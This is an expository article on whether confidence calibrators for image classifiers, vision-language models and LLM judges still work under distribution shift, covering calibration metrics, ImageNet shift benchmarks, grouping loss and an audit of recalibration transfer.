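# Do confidence calibrators fitted on ordinary data still work on adversarial or stylistically different inputs?

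## Confidence, calibration and the kinds of shift

Confidence calibration concerns whether a model's certainty in its answers matches how often they are right. An image classifier that labels a photograph "tabby cat" normally gives a confidence score too, say 0.9, and people base decisions on these scores. A clinic might let software file every scan that scores above 0.95 and send the rest to a radiologist, which is safe only if the software reads about 95% of the filed scans correctly. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tested a 110-layer classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that its confidence differed from its accuracy by 16.5 percentage points on average. Dividing the network's output scores by one well-chosen number reduced the gap to 1.3 points.

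That one-number fix is the best-known post-hoc calibrator, a small function fitted on labelled examples after training that changes a model's confidence but not its answers. Guo and colleagues assumed that the fitting and test data came from the same distribution, which is not guaranteed in deployment. An engineer may fit a calibrator on ordinary photographs (the source data), and the system may then receive sketches, foggy pictures or images altered by an attacker (the target data).

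### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 attached to a model's answer and read as the chance that the answer is right. A classifier usually derives it from its logits, the raw scores it outputs for each class. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the values are positive and add up to 1. The largest value is the confidence in the predicted class. This calculation does not guarantee that the value is a real probability of being right. The term "confidence" remains in use, although Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, advise against it because it has no mathematical meaning in this context.

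A confidence score is calibrated if, for every value *p*, the answers given confidence *p* are right a fraction *p* of the time. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. This definition covers only the model's top answer. A stricter one applies the same condition to the probability of every class, including the unlikely ones, which matter to a doctor considering a rare diagnosis.

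Discrimination, unlike calibration, depends only on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get the same 70 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 30 mistakes. The second gives each right answer 0.99 and each wrong one 0.95. A cut-off at 0.97 separates right from wrong perfectly, but the model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.70. The second model is more useful for sorting answers for review, although the first gives a better estimate of the odds that a given answer is right.

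### How to measure them

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin *m*, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in that bin, and *n* is the total number of answers. For example, in a set of 100 answers, 60 might have confidence 0.9, with 75% of them right, and the other 40 might have confidence 0.6, with 60% of them right. Confidence in the first bin is 0.15 above its accuracy, and confidence in the second equals its accuracy, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

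Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and coin-flipping gives 0.5. Two further measures respond to both properties at once. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence *p* and outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

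Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called cross-entropy or log loss, takes the probability *q* that the model put on the true class:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ log qᵢ

Lower is better for both, and a model minimises the expected value of either by reporting the true probabilities. NLL penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. If the only two outcomes are "right" and "wrong", a right answer at 0.9 confidence has an NLL of 0.11, a wrong one at 0.9 has an NLL of 2.3, and a wrong one at 0.999 has an NLL of 6.9.

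The same 100 answers show how the four measures differ. The table gives each measure's value for the original confidences, for corrected confidences (0.9 replaced by 0.75), and for a simple baseline that assigns every answer the overall accuracy, 0.69.

| Confidence attached | ECE | AUROC | Brier | NLL (right/wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.222 | 0.66 |
| Corrected: 0.75 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.209 | 0.61 |
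| Constant: 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.214 | 0.62 |

Correction removes the calibration error but does not improve the ranking. The corrected scores and the constant score have the same ECE, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a confidence score is useful.

ECE also depends on where the bins fall. Suppose 50 answers have confidence 0.9, another 50 have 0.7, and 80% of each group are right. Bins of width 0.1 separate the groups and give an ECE of 0.1, but in a single wide bin the two errors cancel and ECE is 0. Bins with few answers tend to inflate ECE, because it uses the absolute value of each gap and so counts chance fluctuations as error. For example, ten answers with confidence 0.8 and a true 80% chance of being right will show an average gap of about 0.1 by chance.

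Researchers group answers into bins differently. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), a study of image classifiers under shift, uses 15 bins that hold equal numbers of answers. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), a study of vision-language models, uses ten bins of equal width. The Brier score varies too, since Hekler and colleagues sum it over all classes and take the square root. It is therefore much safer to compare results within one study than between studies.

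### Calibrators, from one parameter upwards

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one fitted number, the temperature *T*. If there are two classes and the winning logit leads by 3, softmax gives a confidence of 0.95. With *T* = 1.5, the lead shrinks to 2 and the confidence to 0.88. A temperature above 1 lowers an overconfident model's confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises an underconfident model's confidence. The order of the classes for each image stays the same, so the predicted label never changes.

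To find *T*, an engineer runs the trained model on a fresh set of labelled examples and picks the value with the lowest NLL. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that the loss is a convex function of 1/*T*, with exactly one minimum if the model makes at least one mistake on the calibration set, so the search is easy. If the model makes no mistakes, as can easily happen when it is accurate and the set is small, the loss keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, and the confidence in every answer approaches 100%. Forbidding temperatures below 1 prevents this, but it also prevents the correction that an underconfident model needs.

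Mattei and Loureiro also show that, at the optimal temperature, the rescaled model's average expected loss under its own probabilities equals its average loss on the calibration set. The fitted temperature therefore reflects how overconfident the model was, on average, on the source data, and gives no information about other data.

Vector scaling and matrix scaling are more flexible versions of temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling applies a full linear transformation to the logits. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters. When Guo and colleagues fitted it on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, it overfitted the calibration set, and the ECE of their 110-layer network rose from 16.5% to 25.5%. Vector scaling and temperature scaling both reduced it to 1.3%. Such overfitting happens without any change in the kind of data, so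 it is a separate problem from failure under shift. Ensemble temperature scaling is a milder extension that uses fitted weights to mix the temperature-scaled probabilities, the raw probabilities and a uniform distribution.

Platt scaling, an older method related to temperature scaling, adjusts a single score *z* using two parameters, *a* and *b*. It outputs σ(*az* + *b*), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The offset *b* allows Platt scaling to change a confidence of 0.5. Temperature scaling of a single yes-or-no confidence always leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct this error if a model's answers at 0.5 are right only 40% of the time.

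Isotonic regression does not assume a particular curve. It fits the non-decreasing step function that is closest, in squared error, to the observed outcomes (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Suppose three equally large groups of answers have confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and are right 50%, 70% and 60% of the time. The last two accuracies are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression pools those groups and outputs 0.5, 0.65 and 0.65. The number of steps grows with the data, which makes the method flexible but less stable on small sets.

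Spline calibration estimates accuracy from running totals, without using bins. Gupta and colleagues sort the calibration examples from lowest to highest confidence, plot the cumulative share of correct answers, and fit a smooth curve made of a few cubic pieces to the points. The slope of the curve at any position estimates the accuracy at that confidence level and becomes the new confidence.

These methods affect discrimination differently. Afrin and Shihab (2026) state in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a strictly increasing calibrator acting on a single score leaves AUROC exactly the same. Platt scaling with a positive *a* satisfies this condition. Standard isotonic regression creates ties, as in the example above, so it can change AUROC a little. The spline fit of Gupta and colleagues does not force the curve's slope to rise, so it can reorder answers.

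Temperature scaling preserves the order of images' confidences when there are two classes, but with many classes it can change that order, even though each image keeps its label. For example, if one image's top class leads a single close rival by 2 logits, with every other class far behind, its confidence is 0.88. If a second image's top class leads each of 999 rivals by 9 logits, its confidence is 0.89. At *T* = 1.5, these confidences become 0.79 and 0.29. AUROC can therefore change after temperature scaling even when nothing has gone wrong.

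### Two kinds of vision-language model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can sort images into classes the user describes, whereas an ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of classes built into its last layer. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector called an embedding. Contrastive learning on a huge number of captioned images pulled the embedding of each picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, the user writes a short description of each candidate class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), and the model picks the description whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to that of the image. Because these similarities differ only slightly, the model multiplies them by a learned constant, about 100 in OpenAI's released models, before applying softmax. With two candidates,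 similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 become 30 and 27, which gives a confidence of 0.95. CLIP therefore has a temperature built in from training, and its confidence depends on which descriptions the user supplies and how they are worded.

In a generative vision-language model, a vision encoder converts the picture into a sequence of visual tokens, the model places these before the text of the question, and a language model then generates an answer word by word. Because the model doesn't choose from a list of candidates, there is no obvious single number to use as its confidence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues test several measures: the average probability of the generated words, a percentage the model gives when asked, and the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether its answer was correct. Deciding which answers are right also takes more work than with a classifier, because "a Persian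 cat" and "cat, Persian breed" should both count. Khanmohammadi and colleagues use a separate language model as the grader.

### Confidence probes

Another option is to estimate confidence from the model's internal state instead of its output. A confidence probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's activations or embeddings to predict whether the model's answer is right. "Frozen" means that the model's own weights never change. To build a probe, researchers run the model on a large set of questions with known answers. For each question, they save a vector of internal activations, typically several thousand numbers from the final layer, and record whether the model's answer was correct. They then train a small network to turn the vector into a probability of correctness.

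Some probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, so that a system could refuse or redirect the question. Others read them at the end of the finished answer, or collect them from every layer.

A standard calibrator receives only the confidence or the logits, and with a single score it can do little more than map each score to a new value. A probe reads the model's activations, so it can produce a completely new ranking and improve discrimination as well as calibration. It can also degrade more when the data change, because the activation patterns that accompanied correct answers in the source data may not accompany them elsewhere.

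Researchers describe all of these tools as lightweight, but their sizes vary widely. Temperature scaling has one parameter and Platt scaling has two. The probes that Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained range from 21,778 to 11.3 million parameters, and their own method averages 1.6 million. Even the largest probe is at most 0.13% of the size of the underlying vision-language models, but it has far more room than temperature scaling to learn peculiarities of the source data.

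### What can change between source and target

A calibrator still works on new data if the share of correct answers at each confidence level is the same as in the source data. Target data can differ from source data in many ways, and researchers have built test sets for several of these differences based on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

The mildest shift is in ImageNet-V2, whose makers collected 10,000 new photographs by following the original ImageNet procedure. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) report in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that accuracy still fell by 11 to 14% across a wide range of models, though a later reanalysis that corrected for biases in the collection put the drop at 3.6%.

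*Corruption* degrades an image without changing its content. ImageNet-C adds algorithmically generated noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to the ImageNet validation images. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of training techniques and network designs, lists 15 corruption types at five levels of severity, and Hekler and colleagues use a version with 19. The severity levels make ImageNet-C especially useful for studying calibration, because a researcher can increase the shift step by step and see where a calibrator stops helping.

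*Style shift* changes how things are depicted while the classes stay the same. The original ImageNet annotators had instructions to leave out paintings and drawings, so a model trained only on ImageNet has seen hardly any. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues found mainly on Flickr with queries such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami" and "tattoo", and checked by hand in two rounds. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs from these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Both error rates use the same 200 classes because choosing among 200 options is easier than choosing among 1,000, and that difference would otherwise be mixed with the effect of style.

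*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which contains only sketch-like images and matches the ImageNet validation set in categories and size. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so results on the two sets are not fully independent.

The word "adversarial" has two meanings in this field, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about calibrators. *Naturally adversarial images* are unaltered photographs that someone collected because a classifier got them wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from such images in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 photographs and discarded every one that their ResNet-50 models classified correctly, along with any for which either model gave the true class more than 15%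 confidence, which left 8,925. They cut these to 1,452 by thinning out repeats of the same misclassification, then picked 80 clear ones by eye. The full set has 7,500 images in 200 classes. The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly, whereas DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, classifies about 2% correctly.

An *adversarial perturbation*, by contrast, is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to mislead a model. The picture looks the same to a person, and the attacker can choose what to target, including the confidence score itself. The photographs in ImageNet-A were already hard when they were selected, and no attacker altered them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that most perturbations computed against one model fool only models of the same family, while their photographs fooled every family they tried. A calibrator's results on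 ImageNet-A are therefore evidence of how it handles difficult photographs, but very little evidence of how it handles attacks.

*New classes* change the list of possible answers. For a classifier with a fixed list, a picture of something outside it has no right answer, so any confidence above zero is too high. ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A, contains 2,000 such pictures. With CLIP, the user can add a description of the new class, so that a right answer exists. It is still unclear whether a temperature fitted with one list of descriptions works with another.

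*New tasks* change the question itself. Khanmohammadi and colleagues train their probes on questions about everyday photographs and test them on medical scans and financial charts, among other things. Afrin and Shihab study language models that judge other models' answers, fitting a calibrator on one kind of problem and applying it to another. In their experiments, the standard of correctness also changes. An arithmetic answer counts as right if the final number matches, a program if it passes its tests, and a summary if it overlaps enough with a reference text. A confidence of 0.8 could be accurate under one of these rules and wrong under another, even if the judging model worked the same way on both tasks.

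## What must stay the same for a calibrator to transfer

Suppose an engineer has a perfect calibrator for the source data. Whenever the model's raw score is *s*, it outputs the exact share of source answers with that score that were right. Call this share R(s). The calibrator stays the same when the target data arrive, so an answer with raw score *s* still gets R(s). If the share of right answers at that score is now R′(s), the calibrator is wrong by the difference, and its calibration error on the target data is the average difference:

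target error = average over target answers of |R′(s) − R(s)|

This is zero only if R′(s) equals R(s) at every score that occurs in the target data, which is the transfer condition. (The formula assumes that different raw scores get different outputs. If the calibrator merges some scores, as isotonic regression does, errors in opposite directions can cancel, and the true figure can be smaller.)

A calibrator can transfer even if overall accuracy changes, as long as answers with the same score are right equally often in the source and target data. Suppose 80% of source answers have a score of 0.9 and are right 90% of the time, while the rest have a score of 0.5 and are right half the time. Overall accuracy is 82%. If the proportions are reversed in the target data but answers at each score are right as often as before, accuracy falls to 58%. Average confidence also falls to 58%, so the calibrator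 works as well as it did on the source data.

A calibrator can also fail when the transfer condition holds, because real calibrators are imperfect even on source data. For example, a calibrator's output might be 0.10 too high for all raw scores below 0.5. If 2% of source answers have such scores, the flaw adds only 0.002 to the source error, and the engineer will probably never notice it. If half of the target answers have such scores, it adds 0.05 to the target error. Temperature scaling is vulnerable to this problem because the scores that are common in the source data largely determine its single parameter.

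### One score can cover easy and hard images

Much of the research on calibration under shift assumes *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct label does not. For example, the correct label for a photo of a tabby cat is the same with or without fog. A calibrator can still fail under covariate shift, because images of very different difficulty can share a confidence score, and a change in the mix of those images can change the accuracy at that score.

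Suppose a model assigns 0.8 confidence to both easy and hard images. In both the source and target data, it is right on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones.

| | Easy images | Hard images | Right answers at score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 75% | 25% | 80% |
| Target | 25% | 75% | 60% |

The score of 0.8 is exactly right on the source data but 20 points too high on the target data, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of image has not changed. No function of the score alone can be correct on both datasets, because it would have to map 0.8 to two different outputs.

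Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) proved in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, calibration carries over if and only if the average true probability of the label at each score is the same in the source and target data. This is a weaker requirement than matching the two sets of inputs. In their example, the inputs shift but calibration does not change. Each input is a number *x*, centred on −0.5 in the source data and on 0.5 in the target data. The model's score is 1 − x²/4, and the true probability is 1 − |x|/2. A score of 0.75 can come from *x* = −1 or *x* = 1. About 73% of the source inputs with this score are at −1, and about 73% of the target inputs are at 1, but the true probability is 0.5 at both points. At this score, the model is therefore overconfident by 0.25 on both datasets, and a calibrator that learned to replace 0.75 with 0.5 would be right on both.

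A calibrator can therefore still work under covariate shift if either the mix of images at each score stays the same or the images at each score are equally hard. The second condition is safer to rely on because it protects against any change in the mix. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) shows how to measure departures from this second condition. It splits a model's expected loss into three parts: calibration loss, an irreducible part due to randomness in the labels, and *grouping loss*, which comes from giving the same score to inputs with different true probabilities. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among inputs with the same score. In the example above, it is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.03 at score 0.8, even though the source calibration error is zero. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024)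 makes the same point about language models, where errors above and below the score cancel out and the calibration plot doesn't show them.

Nobody knows the true probability for a single photograph, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the grouping loss. They sorted images into bins by confidence and used half the data to learn how to split each bin in two, based on the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. On the other half, they checked whether accuracy differed between the two parts. Across 15 vision models trained on ImageNet, they found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most of the networks had a substantial amount on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. Results on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C were similar. Isotonic regression did not remove the grouping loss. After recalibration on ImageNet-R, a small ConvNeXt classifier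 was calibrated overall, but strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on the other. After looking at the images, the researchers thought the parts differed in realism or in the type of rendition.

A calibrator fitted on all of ImageNet-R would then probably be wrong on a target set containing only tattoos or only toys. The near-zero grouping loss on ordinary photographs doesn't rule out large errors after a similar shift. If 99% of the images at some score are easy and 1% are hard, with the same accuracies as before, grouping loss is only about 0.0016, but the calibrator would be wrong by almost 40 points on a target set containing only hard images.

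One response is to require the calibrator to be accurate within many subgroups of the source data as well as overall, which is called multicalibration. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives such a guarantee for predicted quantiles (a 90% quantile should exceed the true value 90% of the time). Suppose the predictions are accurate on the source data, to within a tolerance α, under every weighting function *h* in a chosen family. If the target data look like the source data reweighted by one of those functions, the average error on the target is less than α divided by the average of *h* over the source data. For example, let *h* be 1 for sketches and 0 for everything else. If 2% of the source images are sketches and α is 0.001, the bound for a target set of sketches is 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05. The guarantee weakens as the subgroup becomes rarer in the source data, and there is no guarantee for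 sketches if the source data contain none.

### Images selected because a model gets them wrong

ImageNet-A is an extreme case of a changed mix, because its makers kept only photographs that their two ResNet-50 models got wrong. The labels have not changed, so this still counts as covariate shift. But those two models have zero accuracy at every confidence level, so any confidence a calibrator gives them on these photographs is error. Even an infinite temperature would leave some error, since with 200 classes the top softmax probability cannot fall below 1/200.

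For other models, the effect depends on how much their mistakes overlap with ResNet-50's. In the earlier example with score 0.8, suppose the "hard" images are those that ResNet-50 gets wrong. A second model gives 0.8 to both kinds and is right on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Filtering leaves only the hard ones, so the model's accuracy at that score falls from 80% to 50%. If its mistakes were unrelated to ResNet-50's, it would be right equally often on both kinds, and filtering would not hurt its calibration.

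Different models fail on many of the same ImageNet-A images, but some fail more often than others. Hendrycks and colleagues report that ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal photographs from ImageNet-A's 200 classes right. On ImageNet-A itself, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch gets 2.2%, the deeper ResNet-152 gets 6.1%, Res2Net-152 (a variant with redesigned internal blocks) gets 22.4%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, gets 28.2%. Accuracy alone does not determine how badly a calibrator will fail, because a model that is usually wrong can still be calibrated if its confidence is low.

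Suppose the selection is less drastic and keeps all the wrong answers but only a random quarter of the right ones. At a score of 0.8, the odds of being right fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so the true rate is 50%. At 0.95, they fall from 19:1 to 4.75:1, or 83%. The log odds fall by the same amount at every score, a change that the offset in Platt scaling can correct. Temperature scaling of a single score has no offset, so it can't fix this even with target labels.

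Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, ran a similar experiment but changed the calibration set instead of the test set. Their ResNet-152 made about 27 mistakes for every 100 right answers on the original ImageNet calibration set. From this set they drew new ones with different ratios of wrong to right answers, fitted temperature scaling and spline calibration on each, and tested the results on ordinary ImageNet images. Both methods worked well when the ratio was close to the original and worse when it was very different. The ratio matters because right answers have a negative log-likelihood close to zero and wrong answers a much higher one, so a calibration set with more mistakes pushes the fit towards lower confidence.

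A calibrator can remain perfect on data where the model is much less accurate, as in the earlier example where accuracy fell from 82% to 58%. Zou and colleagues conclude that calibrators fail on shifted data because those data are harder, meaning that the model makes more mistakes on them. This is probably right for many benchmarks, but their experiment could not have produced a case like the earlier example. They changed the difficulty by choosing images according to whether the model got them right, which alters the accuracy at each score.

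### Correcting the source error can make things worse

An engineer may care more about whether using a calibrator is better than using none than about whether it stays accurate. That depends heavily on whether the original model was overconfident or underconfident.

Suppose one model is underconfident on the source data, so scaling raises its confidence by 0.10. A second model is overconfident on the same data, so scaling lowers its confidence by 0.10. On the target data, both are right 60% of the time.

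| | Underconfident model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Source confidence, raw | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Source confidence, scaled | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Target accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Target confidence, raw | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Target confidence, scaled | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Target gap, raw | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Target gap, scaled | 0.12 | 0.12 |

After scaling, both models are overconfident by 0.12 on the target data. This is a big improvement for the second model, but it is six times the first model's previous error. The first model's underconfidence had been cancelling most of the effect of the shift, and scaling removed that underconfidence.

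Let *u* be confidence minus accuracy on the source data, and let *d* be the amount the shift adds to this difference. The raw model's gap on the target data is |u + d|. A calibrator that subtracts *u* leaves a gap of |d|, assuming that it moves average confidence by about the same amount on both datasets, which is only roughly true. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so *d* is usually positive. When it is, calibration always helps an overconfident model, but it helps an underconfident one only if the underconfidence is more than twice as large as *d*.

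This fits what Hekler and colleagues found. The newer classifiers they tested were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and corruption brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. For one of them, EVA, a temperature fitted on ordinary photographs raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of ImageNet-C's five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. The rule can also explain why ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shift, yet scaling increased its calibration error on ImageNet-A. Both happen if a model's underconfidence on ordinary data is between one and two times *d*. The model is then still underconfident on the target data, but scaling makes it overconfident by more than it was underconfident.

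The two models in the table violate the transfer condition by the same amount, so a calibrator that makes calibration worse does not necessarily violate the condition more than one that improves calibration.

### Why ranking is a separate matter

A calibrator that is a strictly increasing function of a single score does not change discrimination, as measured by AUROC. AUROC depends only on how often the score *a* of a randomly drawn right answer is higher than the score *b* of a randomly drawn wrong answer, and how often the two are equal. If the calibrator *g* is strictly increasing, then g(a) > g(b) exactly when *a* > *b*, and g(a) = g(b) exactly when *a* = *b*, so AUROC is the same before and after calibration.

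The argument doesn't depend on where the data came from, so it holds on sketches and corrupted images as well as on the source data. AUROC may well be lower on the sketches, but that drop comes from the model, and the calibrator can neither cause nor repair it. A good AUROC on target data is also no evidence that the calibrated probabilities are right. If a hospital sends the least confident tenth of its scans to a radiologist, calibration won't change which scans it sends, but if it sends every scan with confidence below 0.95, calibration may change the set a lot.

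The condition "a single score" matters because, as the previous section showed, temperature scaling can reorder images by softmax confidence when there are more than two classes. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that this cannot happen if the confidence score is the largest logit or the margin between the top two logits, since dividing by the temperature rescales every image's score by the same factor. Methods that merge scores can also lose information. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) notes that histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, may leave only about ten distinct values, too few to separate certain from uncertain answers finely.

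A per-sample temperature, one that depends on the image, can change which images get higher confidence than others. Suppose there are two classes, and the top logit leads by 3 for one image and by 2 for another, giving confidences of 0.95 and 0.88. If the method assigns the first image a temperature of 3 and the second a temperature of 1, the leads become 1 and 2 and the confidences become 0.73 and 0.88, so the second image now has the higher confidence. A confidence probe can also reorder inputs, since it uses activations and not just the score.

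Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested how much changing the confidence ranking helps a selective classifier, which answers only when its confidence is high enough. They measured how far its accuracy fell short of what a perfect ranking would achieve. On CIFAR-100, with three sizes of network, temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks, which does change the ranking, reduced the shortfall most. The shortfall also grew as they corrupted the images more severely.

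A probe can improve on the confidence score only if there is grouping loss, meaning that the model is more likely to be right on some images than on others with the same score. Rabanser and Papernot make this precise by drawing on a theorem that links multicalibration to predicting a model's own errors. If no second predictor can find the errors better than the confidence score does, the model is effectively multicalibrated. A probe can therefore help most where easy and hard images share a score, which is also where an ordinary calibrator is most vulnerable to a change in their proportions. However, as noted earlier, the activation patterns the probe learns from source data may not carry over to new inputs.

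### What a fall in accuracy can reveal

Estimating accuracy on the target data takes far fewer labelled examples than checking each score separately. The overall gap between average confidence and accuracy is a lower bound on calibration error. Calibration error averages the *sizes* of the gaps at each score, while positive and negative gaps can cancel in the overall gap, so the overall gap can't be larger. Both scaled models in the table above have average confidence 0.72 and accuracy 0.60, so their target calibration error must be at least 0.12.

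Afrin and Shihab turn this into a lower bound based on the drop in accuracy from source to target. If average confidence matched accuracy on the source data, the target calibration error is at least the drop in accuracy minus the drop in average calibrated confidence. For the underconfident model, accuracy fell by 0.25 and scaled confidence by 0.13, which gives 0.12 again. A large drop in accuracy therefore implies a large calibration error only if confidence falls by much less.

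A small gap between average confidence and accuracy doesn't show that individual scores are well calibrated. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which half the answers have a score of 0.25 and half 0.75, and both scores are accurate on the source data. In one target domain, nothing changes. In a second, answers scored 0.25 are right 75% of the time and those scored 0.75 are right only 25% of the time. Average confidence is 0.5 and accuracy is 50% in all three domains, but calibration error is zero in the first target domain and 0.5 in the second.

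They also prove that unlabelled target data is not enough to calibrate a model on the target domain without further assumptions. For example, a target domain might consist of one input, on which the model's answer is right either 25% or 75% of the time. The input looks the same in both cases, so any method must give it the same confidence, and that confidence will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Calibration therefore requires either target labels or an assumption such as covariate shift, under which importance weighting (counting some source examples more than others) can in principle work.

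In a September 2026 audit, Afrin and Shihab tested how useful the accuracy gap is as a warning in practice on text. They used 13 language models as judges, 12 of them open models with 1.1 to 9.2 billion parameters and one a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then wrote a number between 0 and 1 for how correct the answer was. The questions covered eight domains, including arithmetic, programming and summarisation, with 40 questions in each. The researchers fitted calibrators on 24 questions from one domain and tested them on 24 from another, keeping the remaining 16 in each domain to estimate accuracy gaps. Including a repeat with answers from a second model, they tested 1,176 transfers.

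The table gives the main results for the 448 transfers in the primary set, which covers eight of the judges. The average Brier score before calibration was 0.414.

| Calibrator | Change in Brier score | Share of transfers made worse | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.611 |
| Temperature, source domain | −0.147 | 13% | 0.611 |
| Platt, source domain | −0.052 | 34% | 0.588 |
| Isotonic, source domain | −0.078 | 33% | 0.589 |
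| Temperature, all domains but the target | −0.163 | 17% | 0.611 |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% | 0.611 |
| Platt, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% | 0.599 |

Temperature scaling seems to transfer well here, but much of the gain may come from pulling extreme scores towards the middle, which helps almost anywhere when the raw scores are as bad as these were. Even after source-fitted temperature scaling, the average Brier score was 0.267, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by writing 0.5 every time. Platt scaling probably did more harm because it also carries over an offset that reflects how often answers were right in the source domain. In a fifth of the source fits, its slope fell almost to zero, which made the output nearly constant and also explains the lower AUROC.

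Results for the stronger judges support this reading. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a better initial Brier score, 0.299, and source-fitted Platt scaling made 55% of their transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and the same scaling raised its average Brier score by 0.052, though this result comes from one judge and 56 transfers.

The accuracy gap was a poor predictor of how much Platt scaling changed the Brier score. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 with the second set of answers. Computing the gap from the same labels used to score the calibrators, an easy mistake with small datasets, would have raised the correlation to 0.44. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 labelled target questions was a better predictor of the Brier score after calibration, with both sets of answers.

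The audit used text, judges that wrote their confidence as a number, and only 40 questions per domain, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to image classifiers. The bounds and counterexamples, however, apply to any confidence score.

Afrin and Shihab also built a formal test that rejects a calibrator when its error on the target domain exceeds a chosen tolerance by more than sampling error could explain. With 16 labels per domain, the allowance for sampling error was so large that the test never rejected anything. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.10, it rejected 13% of the bad calibrators with 1,024 target labels and none with 256. Fitting a new temperature on just 16 target labels gave the best average result in the table.

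## Image classifiers: how the benefit shrinks as shift grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran one of the first large tests of calibration under shift. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, fitted a temperature on clean held-out images, and measured ECE on 80 corrupted versions of the test set (16 types of corruption at five strengths). For comparison, they tested an ensemble that averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the corrupted sets.

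| | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

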